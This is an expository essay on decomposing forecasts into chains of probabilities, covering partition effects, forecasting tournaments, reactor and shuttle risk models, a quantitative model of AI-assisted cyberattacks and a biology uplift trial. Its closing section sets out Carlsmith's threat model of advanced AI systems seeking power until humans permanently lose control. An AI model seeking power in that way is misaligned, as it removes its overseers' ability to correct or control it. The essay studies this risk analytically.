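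### How the question divides the range

A list of events can affect the probabilities people give even when it doesn't remind them of anything. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an even split across the events an analyst lists. Each probability is drawn towards a third when there are three events and towards a fifth when there are five. This effect, called partition dependence, matters because analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing the events.

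Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone often use ranges of dates. Suppose one survey offers three options: before 2030, 2030 to 2034, and 2035 or later. A second survey divides the last option into 2035 to 2039, 2040 to 2049, and 2050 or later. Splitting the probability evenly among the options would put 33% on "2035 or later" in the first survey and 60% in the second. If a forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and her answers fall halfway between her belief and an even split, she would report about 32% in the first survey and 45% in the second. The halfway point is an illustrative assumption, and the effect is presumably weaker for people who know the subject well.

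The fault-tree experiment fits this account in one respect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. But people gave a branch more weight when it was split into two. The difference seems to have come from the number of separate estimates people made for the same causes. A forecaster who divides the risks from AI misuse into six categories and the risks from accidents into two should expect misuse to get a larger share for that reason alone.

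The wording of a question about conditional probability can matter even more. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which people estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many people die out of every 100,000 who have a heart attack, and their average answer was about 13,000, reasonably close to the true figure of 16,250. Another group estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each one who dies, and their answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000. A third group was told how many people had died and estimated how many had survived, which implied about 27,500. All the groups were judging the same conditional probability, but the highest answer was more than 200 times the lowest.

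This means that a forecast built from a chain of conditions can go wrong in the probabilities as well as in the list of conditions. Someone estimating the chance that employers hand work over to capable AI systems could ask how many firms out of 100 would do so, or how many would do so for each firm that refused. If her two answers imply very different probabilities, she doesn't yet have an estimate reliable enough to multiply with the others.

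### How thin the evidence is

In their 2006 review, Lawrence and colleagues were surprised by how little research the previous 25 years had produced on the value of decomposition. Apart from the studies of special events and seasonal swings already described, the main success they mention is a 1993 study by Armstrong and Collopy, who improved forecasts by using a judge's knowledge of what drives a trend to choose and weight statistical methods. That is very different from multiplying the probabilities of six stages.

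niplav's *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* is specifically about multiplying probabilities for yes-or-no events. A commenter pointed out that the evidence against the method was as weak as the evidence for it, so niplav changed the title but still counted the theoretical objections as decent evidence against the method. Another commenter thought the answer had to be "it depends", because only some questions have a helpful decomposition.

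The post relies on a passage from Lawrence and colleagues that doesn't mention either of the experiments at the start of this section. Including them strengthens the case for decomposition only a little, because the one closer to niplav's question found no benefit.

The post proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using either explicit decomposition or a control method, assigned at random. Working in parallel, they could make 70 forecasts in less than six hours. The experiment would be quick, but it could detect only a very large effect. If the Brier scores of single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a guess, then with 35 forecasts per method, a difference of less than about 0.1 between the average scores would be hard to distinguish from luck. An improvement from 0.20 to 0.17 would be worth having, but detecting it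 by the same standard would take about 350 forecasts per method.

Researchers could reduce that number by having different people answer the same questions with each method, since some questions are harder than others. The post doesn't specify what the control group should do, but its members should at least spend the same 20 minutes thinking. The researchers would also have to decide who writes the lists, because the result could depend on how that person divides the question.

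## Forecasting tournaments and the value of exact numbers

Detecting a modest improvement in accuracy takes hundreds of forecasts about real events, and the Good Judgment Project collected almost 900,000. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran the project, which was one of five university teams in tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each year the organisers posed 100 to 150 questions with clear deadlines, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, gave probabilities online, and could change them on any day. Each forecast counted every day until the volunteer changed it, and a volunteer's result on a question was the average of their daily Brier scores. The project paid volunteers for answering enough questions, whether or not they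 were right.

The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits four methods for beating the crowd's simple average: training; teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking; elite teams of the best forecasters; and better formulas for combining everyone's answers. The project called the top 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters. They generally stayed ahead in later years, so luck can't explain most of their success.

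### Fermi-izing a question

*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives a prominent place to decomposition, which is not one of those four methods. Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to "Fermi-ize" a question by breaking it into parts, separating what they know from what they don't, and stating their guesses about the rest openly.

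One of the book's examples is a tournament question on whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who died in 2004. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, asked what it would take for the answer to be yes, whereas many people would be tempted to answer a different question, such as whether Israel would have poisoned Arafat. Polonium decays quickly, so Flack first checked whether a laboratory could still detect it after so many years, and learned that it could. Then he considered how it might have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have poisoned him, or someone might have contaminated the body afterwards to incriminate Israel. Flack also noticed that two teams were testing the remains and that a positive result from either would be enough.

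Flack's analysis has one necessary condition followed by several alternative routes, so it avoids the mistake of treating one route as the only one. By splitting the question, Flack also learned what to look up. That may matter more than any arithmetic, because a forecaster who never asks about radioactive decay won't find out that it could decide the question. The Swiss team did report elevated polonium, but one success is weak evidence for the method, and nobody knows what Flack would have answered without splitting the question.

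### The training experiment

The project tested its training much more rigorously. It randomly assigned volunteers to a lesson of less than an hour or to no lesson, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results. The scores below use Brier's original scale, so they are twice what they would be on the modern scale.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
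|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% or 11%, depending on the lesson |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is a good result for an hour's work, and it appeared every year with new questions. Its exact size is less certain. The analysis left out people who attempted 30 questions or fewer, which could distort the comparison if the training affected who kept going. Trained people also revised their forecasts more often, so part of the benefit may have come from keeping up with the news.

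The experiment doesn't show whether decomposition helps, because each lesson combined many techniques. The later versions taught ten principles, none of which was splitting a question into parts. The principles included finding comparison classes (groups of similar past cases), updating on new evidence, using statistical models and understanding the people in power.

The first year came closest to testing decomposition because it had two different lessons. In one, forecasters learned to use comparison classes, averages and models. In the other, they learned to make the probabilities of different outcomes add up properly, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. The second lesson has more in common with decomposition, and it worked about as well as the first. But both lessons also included warnings about common biases, and the control group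 had no lesson, so the warnings, or simply the encouragement to think harder, could account for some of the improvement in both groups.

### What accurate forecasters write

Researchers can also look for useful techniques in forecasters' explanations. In the fourth year, trained volunteers ticked boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts citing comparison classes had better scores than the others. Forecasts citing post-mortems (reviews of past mistakes) had much worse scores. The researchers attribute this to people conducting post-mortems after forecasts that went badly, so the result doesn't show that reviewing mistakes makes people less accurate.

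Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to analyse many written explanations. The best forecasters did more to weigh conflicting considerations, mentioned more comparison classes, and wrote more about the past.

These are correlations too. People who write balanced explanations may know more, spend longer on each question, or check the news more often, any of which could explain their accuracy. Some may settle on a number first and write the explanation afterwards. The same doubts would apply if accurate forecasters were found to split questions more often. To test whether splitting questions improves accuracy, researchers would need to assign it at random, as the project did with its lessons.

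### Rounding the forecasts

The tournament data are more informative about false precision, the critics' complaint that an exact probability such as 34% implies knowledge nobody has about world politics. Vague words, however, can be misunderstood. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he thought they meant the odds were good. *How Much Better Can We Get* (Tetlock, 2016) lists the probabilities that people attach to such phrases, which range from 22% to 89% for "a real possibility".

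Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether the exact numbers contained useful information. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each of 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. If the extra detail had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores, and it might even have improved them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

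The table shows how much worse the scores became. Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage change for each question, then took the mean and median across questions.

| Rounded to | All forecasters, mean (median) | Superforecasters, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bins, narrower at the ends | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
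| Two equal bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding forecasts to a coarser scale reduced superforecasters' accuracy far more than other people's, so vague scales discard the most information from the best forecasters. For forecasters as a whole, rounding to seven bins reduced accuracy very little.

The percentages for superforecasters are so large because rounding can multiply a very small Brier score. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. With seven equal bins, her forecast becomes about 7% and her score rises to 0.0051, almost thirteen times as high, although both scores are excellent. A few questions like this can raise the mean a great deal, so the median is a better guide to the typical loss.

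A little algebra shows where exact numbers matter. If an event has probability $p$ and a forecaster reports $r$, her average Brier score will be

$$p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The second term is the amount that rounding adds to the score. Reporting 40% instead of 37% adds 0.0009 to an average score of 0.233, an increase of 0.4%. Reporting 5% instead of 1% adds 0.0016 to an average score of 0.0099, an increase of 16%. The tournament results have the same pattern. For superforecasters, rounding to seven equal bins raised the mean score by 1.8% for forecasts near 50%, and by 86% for forecasts below 15% or above 85%. Narrowing the bins at the ends removed most of the superforecasters' average loss from rounding without adding any bins.

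Ordinary forecasters used extreme probabilities less well. Rounding their most extreme forecasts to seven equal bins slightly improved the median score. On a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study, also found that narrow bins at the ends of the scale improved many forecasts by guarding against overconfidence. An ordinary forecaster who says 1% may therefore score better by saying 5%.

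A weakness of the method is that nobody in the tournament forecast in words. Friedman and colleagues simulated vague language by rounding each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, but a reader told that something is "remote" might imagine a lower probability than that midpoint. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis using the average forecast in each bin instead.

The researchers also checked whether the results depended on easy questions that were about to close. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. The researchers excluded 109,240 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made in the last two weeks before closing, then divided the rest into three equal groups by the time left until closing. The results were broadly similar in each group, so precision was still useful some months ahead.

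### How finely one person can judge

A small loss of accuracy can be real for a group even if we can't detect it in one person's record. Friedman and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest number of equal bins that each person's forecasts could be rounded into without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. The regression implies between three and four bins for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster.

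These numbers are probably too low, because smaller losses become detectable when someone answers more questions. Tetlock and Gardner report in their book that superforecasters as a group lost accuracy when their forecasts were rounded even to the nearest 5 points, while ordinary forecasters lost little when theirs were rounded to the nearest 20.

Training and teamwork were both associated with finer distinctions between probabilities, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. About half of all forecasts were multiples of ten, but people who avoided such round numbers were no better at making fine distinctions, once the researchers accounted for accuracy and effort. A forecast of "34%" therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecaster can distinguish 34% from 40%.

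### Exact numbers as a sign of confidence

Readers often take an exact number as a sign of confidence. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested this in 2014, in experiments that InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes. Participants judged people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who gave answers such as "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people playing a price-guessing game saw suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some exact ($63). When they chose whose advice to get in later rounds, they preferred the people who had given exact figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the effect concerns perceived confidence, not real expertise, and that a charlatan could exploit it.

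The preference has some basis, since Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, as well as more confident. When people choose their own figures, someone who knows the distance is more likely to say 2,611. But the digits of a decomposed forecast don't show how much the forecaster knows. The forecaster in the software example would have reached 33.6% however little she knew about the three parts.

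It is less clear how far the finding applies to probabilities, since the experiments used distances and prices. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that readers may not take precision as a sign of expertise if they think it is unwarranted. Some evidence also suggests that numbers make readers more careful. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

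One solution is to keep the exact number and say how firm it is. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan. Rounding this to 10% signals that it is a guess, but it also changes the forecast, and readers can't always tell whether a round number is meant as an approximation. Lewis would rather state the estimate and say how much it might change with more work. A forecaster could write "About 12%, but an afternoon's research could move me to 5% or 25%", which gives readers more information than "10%" or "unlikely".

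### How many digits an AI forecast deserves

For an AI question that closes within a few months, such as whether a company will release a model by March, the tournament evidence supports using whole percentages near 0% or 100% if the forecaster has an excellent record. In the middle of the scale, rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 points loses almost no accuracy. The evidence doesn't support decimal places anywhere on the scale, so the 33.6% in the software example should become "about a third", or 34% with a statement of how uncertain it is.

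A forecaster should round only at the end of the calculation, because small changes compound when many probabilities are multiplied. Rounding each of ten stages from 94% to 90% would lower the product from 54% to 35%. If she can't tell 90% from 94% for these stages, she should publish the range from 35% to 54%.

The evidence doesn't extend to questions about what AI will do in 2045. Every tournament question had to close during the study, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. The volunteers could also follow events and revise their answers as a deadline approached. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons,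 but not changes to national borders. So expertise can help over long periods on some subjects. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, so forecasters could start from a past rate, which they don't have for the automation of AI research.

The evidence also doesn't cover probabilities far below 1%. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events, but the tournament used whole percentages, so its data can show the value of saying 1% instead of 7% but not the value of distinguishing between probabilities below 1%. More questions of the same kind would hardly help. If 380 independent events each had a 0.1% chance, most likely none would happen, and the same is true if each had a 0.01% chance. Superforecasters have also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, but we can't tell from their tournament record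 whether they can distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

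## Risk models built from components: reactors, the space shuttle and AI misuse

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents much rarer than the events in forecasting tournaments, including some that have never happened. There are too few such accidents to estimate the risk from past frequency, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, for which they often have records. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, is the most developed form of decomposed forecasting, and some of its forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

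### How the trees work

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to calculate the probabilities on the branches of the event tree.

Imagine a reactor in which a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average. Emergency cooling must then stop the fuel from melting. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, but both run on the same power supply. (All the numbers here are invented.)

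```
Emergency cooling fails
└── OR
    ├── Power supply fails: 0.001
    └── AND
        ├── Pump A fails: 0.01
        └── Pump B fails: 0.01
```

"AND" means that everything below it must fail, and "OR" means that one failure is enough. If the failures are independent, the probability that emergency cooling fails is

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011$$

The event tree combines this with the chance that a pipe breaks and the chance, say 1 in 10, that the containment building lets radioactivity escape after a meltdown.

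| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | about 1 in 1 million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | about 1 in 9 million |

A real assessment does this for thousands of sequences and adds up the results. Even someone who distrusts the total can use the tree to compare safety improvements. In this example, the power supply causes about 90% of cooling failures, so a third pump would lower the risk of a meltdown by only 9%, while a second, independent power supply would lower it by about 91%.

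The total depends heavily on assuming that failures are independent. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance error that disables both pumps. The chance of losing both then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and the risk of a meltdown almost doubles. Engineers call a shared failure like this a common-cause failure, and it can't be detected from the failure rate of a single pump.

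### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of 60 people, who took three years and spent about four million dollars. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

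The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, which would put the chance of core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. It then estimated the harm using 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 or more people, with a chance of one in a million per year. That comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers.

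The NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and the study a pioneering step, but they believed that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, because it had errors in both directions and they had no way to judge which were larger. For example, the study made the risk look larger by using the cautious values that regulators prefer and by giving no credit for the ability of staff to improvise during an accident. Its inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, among other choices, made the risk look smaller. Lewis later said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about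 the uncertainty.

The reviewers also argued that nobody can list every way a reactor can fail. Rasmussen's team had conceded it couldn't prove its list was complete, but thought it probably hadn't missed anything that would change the overall risk much. The car-repair experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that judgment, since even mechanics underestimated how much was missing from a fault tree. Lewis and colleagues particularly doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

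One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, went further, doubting that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. If the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing no melts in that time. The study's estimated rate was 200 times lower than 1 in 100, so nearly all the reassurance came from its model, which might have been wrong.

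People closer to the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it also concluded, as the reviewers had, that the error bars were too narrow, and it put the factor at 13.

The NRC accepted the criticism. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, describes this as a partial rejection, and the NRC kept the method. The NRC says probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in its regulation, alongside engineering judgment.

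### Comparing the estimate with the accident record

In March 1979, six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After a routine fault, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's study had been good at finding weak points, whatever the accuracy of its estimate of total risk. It had identified routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding. The study had also traced the largest part of the risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, which operators of those reactors had dealt with by 1978.

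The American record is too short to test the total well. US power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about 0.2 core melts in that time, with a 20% chance of at least one. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, we would expect about one. The one partial melt that occurred is consistent with either figure. It fits the industry's view less well, because at a rate 12 times lower than the study's estimate, the chance of any melt would have been about 2%.

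The worldwide record looks worse. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 implied about 0.7 core melts. There had been five, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The study covered only water-cooled reactors of the types used in the United States, so this is not a fair test of it. But Fukushima is a clear example of a common cause, because a single tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems and three cores melted. If each reactor had independently had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting that year, the chance of all three melting would have been about 1 in 8 trillion.

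### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

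NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 1 in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The managers supported their figure with component estimates. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes a document that gave failure probabilities for parts of the engine, some as low as 1 in 10 million. He concluded that somebody had chosen them to add up to 1 in 100,000. If so, the total was guessed directly and then divided among the parts, so the component estimates provided no evidence for it.

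A base rate gave a much better estimate. Feynman reported in his appendix that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Challenger broke up because a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters failed.

NASA analysts later estimated the risk of past flights using a component model and what they had learned over the whole programme. They put the risk at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and around 1 in 90 by the end, so the engineers may also have been too optimistic about the early flights. But if the risk was 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was only 8%. NASA may have been lucky, or the later estimate may be somewhat high. The estimate also can't count as a successful forecast, because the analysts already knew which parts had failed.

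Around 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck built another component model, this one of the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. They estimated that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failures. They also drew attention to damage from insulation coming off the external fuel tank and boosters. Columbia was later lost after foam from the tank hit its wing, although the foam struck a panel on the wing's leading edge and not a tile.

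### From machines to people who misuse AI

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, published an attempt to apply this approach to AI. AI companies generally test what a model can do and add safeguards once its capabilities pass a threshold, but the test results don't show how much harm to expect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for estimating that harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

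They started with about 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack types and chose nine as scenarios, from amateur fraud to espionage by states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and kept only those where they expected AI to help the attacker, so the nine can't be used to estimate how often AI makes cyberattacks worse in general.

They then build a model of each scenario from four factors:

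$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The probability of success is itself calculated from a chain of up to 14 stages, taken from a public catalogue of attackers' aims. Murray and colleagues note that narrower stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But an expert judging a broad stage can allow for routes that nobody has listed, and this knowledge is lost when the stage is split. Different experts may also picture different routes, so their combined estimates may not match any attack that could really happen. The method therefore leaves a stage whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. It gives unlisted routes a probability of zero, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

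Experts estimate the probability of success at each stage, assuming the previous stage succeeded. This matches the chain rule only if success at one stage implies success at all earlier ones. An expert who thinks only about the previous stage could make the mistake that critics found in Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination.

The third step is to use incident data, case studies and expert review to set a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. To check that reviewers paid attention, the researchers sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check covered only one reviewer.

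Next they chose two sets of 40 tasks as indicators of what AI can do: Cybench, which comes from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on it.

The fifth step is to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Experts consider several tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they suppose that attackers have an AI system that can do it but nothing harder, and estimate each factor in the model. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate everything again.

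Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run takes all the factors from a single expert, so it doesn't mix one expert's optimism with another's pessimism. If one expert thinks AI will double all four factors and another thinks it will change none of them, their totals are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, which average 8.5. Averaging their estimates for each factor before multiplying would give only $1.5^4$, or about 5. Multiplying averages causes the same kind of underestimate when stages share a cause.

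### Estimates from experts and a language model

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because it alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Some made apparent mistakes, such as one who estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline and another who gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

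For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that the humans had also judged, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. Murray and colleagues report that the human and language model estimates of the increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. No one has checked either set of estimates against real attacks, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

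A few very high values also pulled the average of the human estimates above the middle half of the results. The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same language model.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the estimated damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, they reduced it. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction came from the way it stated its uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with the average

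$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. In an invented example, a baseline with values of 1, 10 and 100 has an average of 23.5. If the language model keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to 10.8. The estimated damage has more than halved, although nobody's best guess has changed. Murray and colleagues noticed that the language model often narrowed skewed ranges in this way.

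The researchers describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out improvements in defence, treat each stage as a complete success or failure, and assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI systems. The models also probably understate rare, very expensive attacks. The researchers published the numbers so that experts could find exactly where they disagree. They found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the totals, so settling a disagreement about one would still leave much of the uncertainty.

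### When help with the parts doesn't show up in the whole

A biology trial shows how hard it is to predict AI's effect on a whole project from its help with single tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on five laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. Using a statistical model of the pooled results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

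The next table shows the result of multiplying the estimate for a typical task. This is arithmetic, not a result from the trial, and it assumes that AI has the same effect on every task.

| Tasks that must all succeed | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 5.4 | 123 |

For five tasks, the range runs from cutting success by more than three-quarters to multiplying it by 123. The high end is impossible here, because 123 times 6.6% is more than 800%. The uncertainty is shared across the tasks because it concerns a single number, the typical effect of AI. If that number is too high for one task, it is probably too high for the others. Treating the uncertainty about each task as independent would wrongly narrow the range to a factor of about 1.3 to 22, which would seem to prove that AI helps.

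The direct comparison is much more informative. People with AI completed the sequence 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a rough 95% range of 0.2 to 2.8. With only nine completions, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate or halved it. Multiplying the central estimate for five tasks would have predicted a fivefold increase, which the trial makes unlikely. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much newer ones would help.

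Trials like this could also test the cyberattack models. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before cybersecurity experiments that compare people working with and without AI, and then check the predictions against the results.

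## Chains of premises about AGI and AI catastrophe

Nobody can run a trial to test whether AI would take power from humanity, and there are no records of past incidents to set a baseline. People who forecast such an event with a chain of conditions therefore have to judge for themselves how likely each condition is. The best-known chain is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity) by 2070.

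### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

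| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
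| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, for instance if someone deploys a dangerous system by accident.

Carlsmith takes some care to condition his estimates on earlier premises. He gives the fourth premise 65% because, if the second and third are true, people are probably already building systems that are both tempting and dangerous. He doesn't go higher because he expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response. He gives the third premise only 40%, although he thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power in any circumstances. The premise is false if a system behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he expects testing to reveal many problems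 before release.

He also presents the 5% as a rounded guess. The total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

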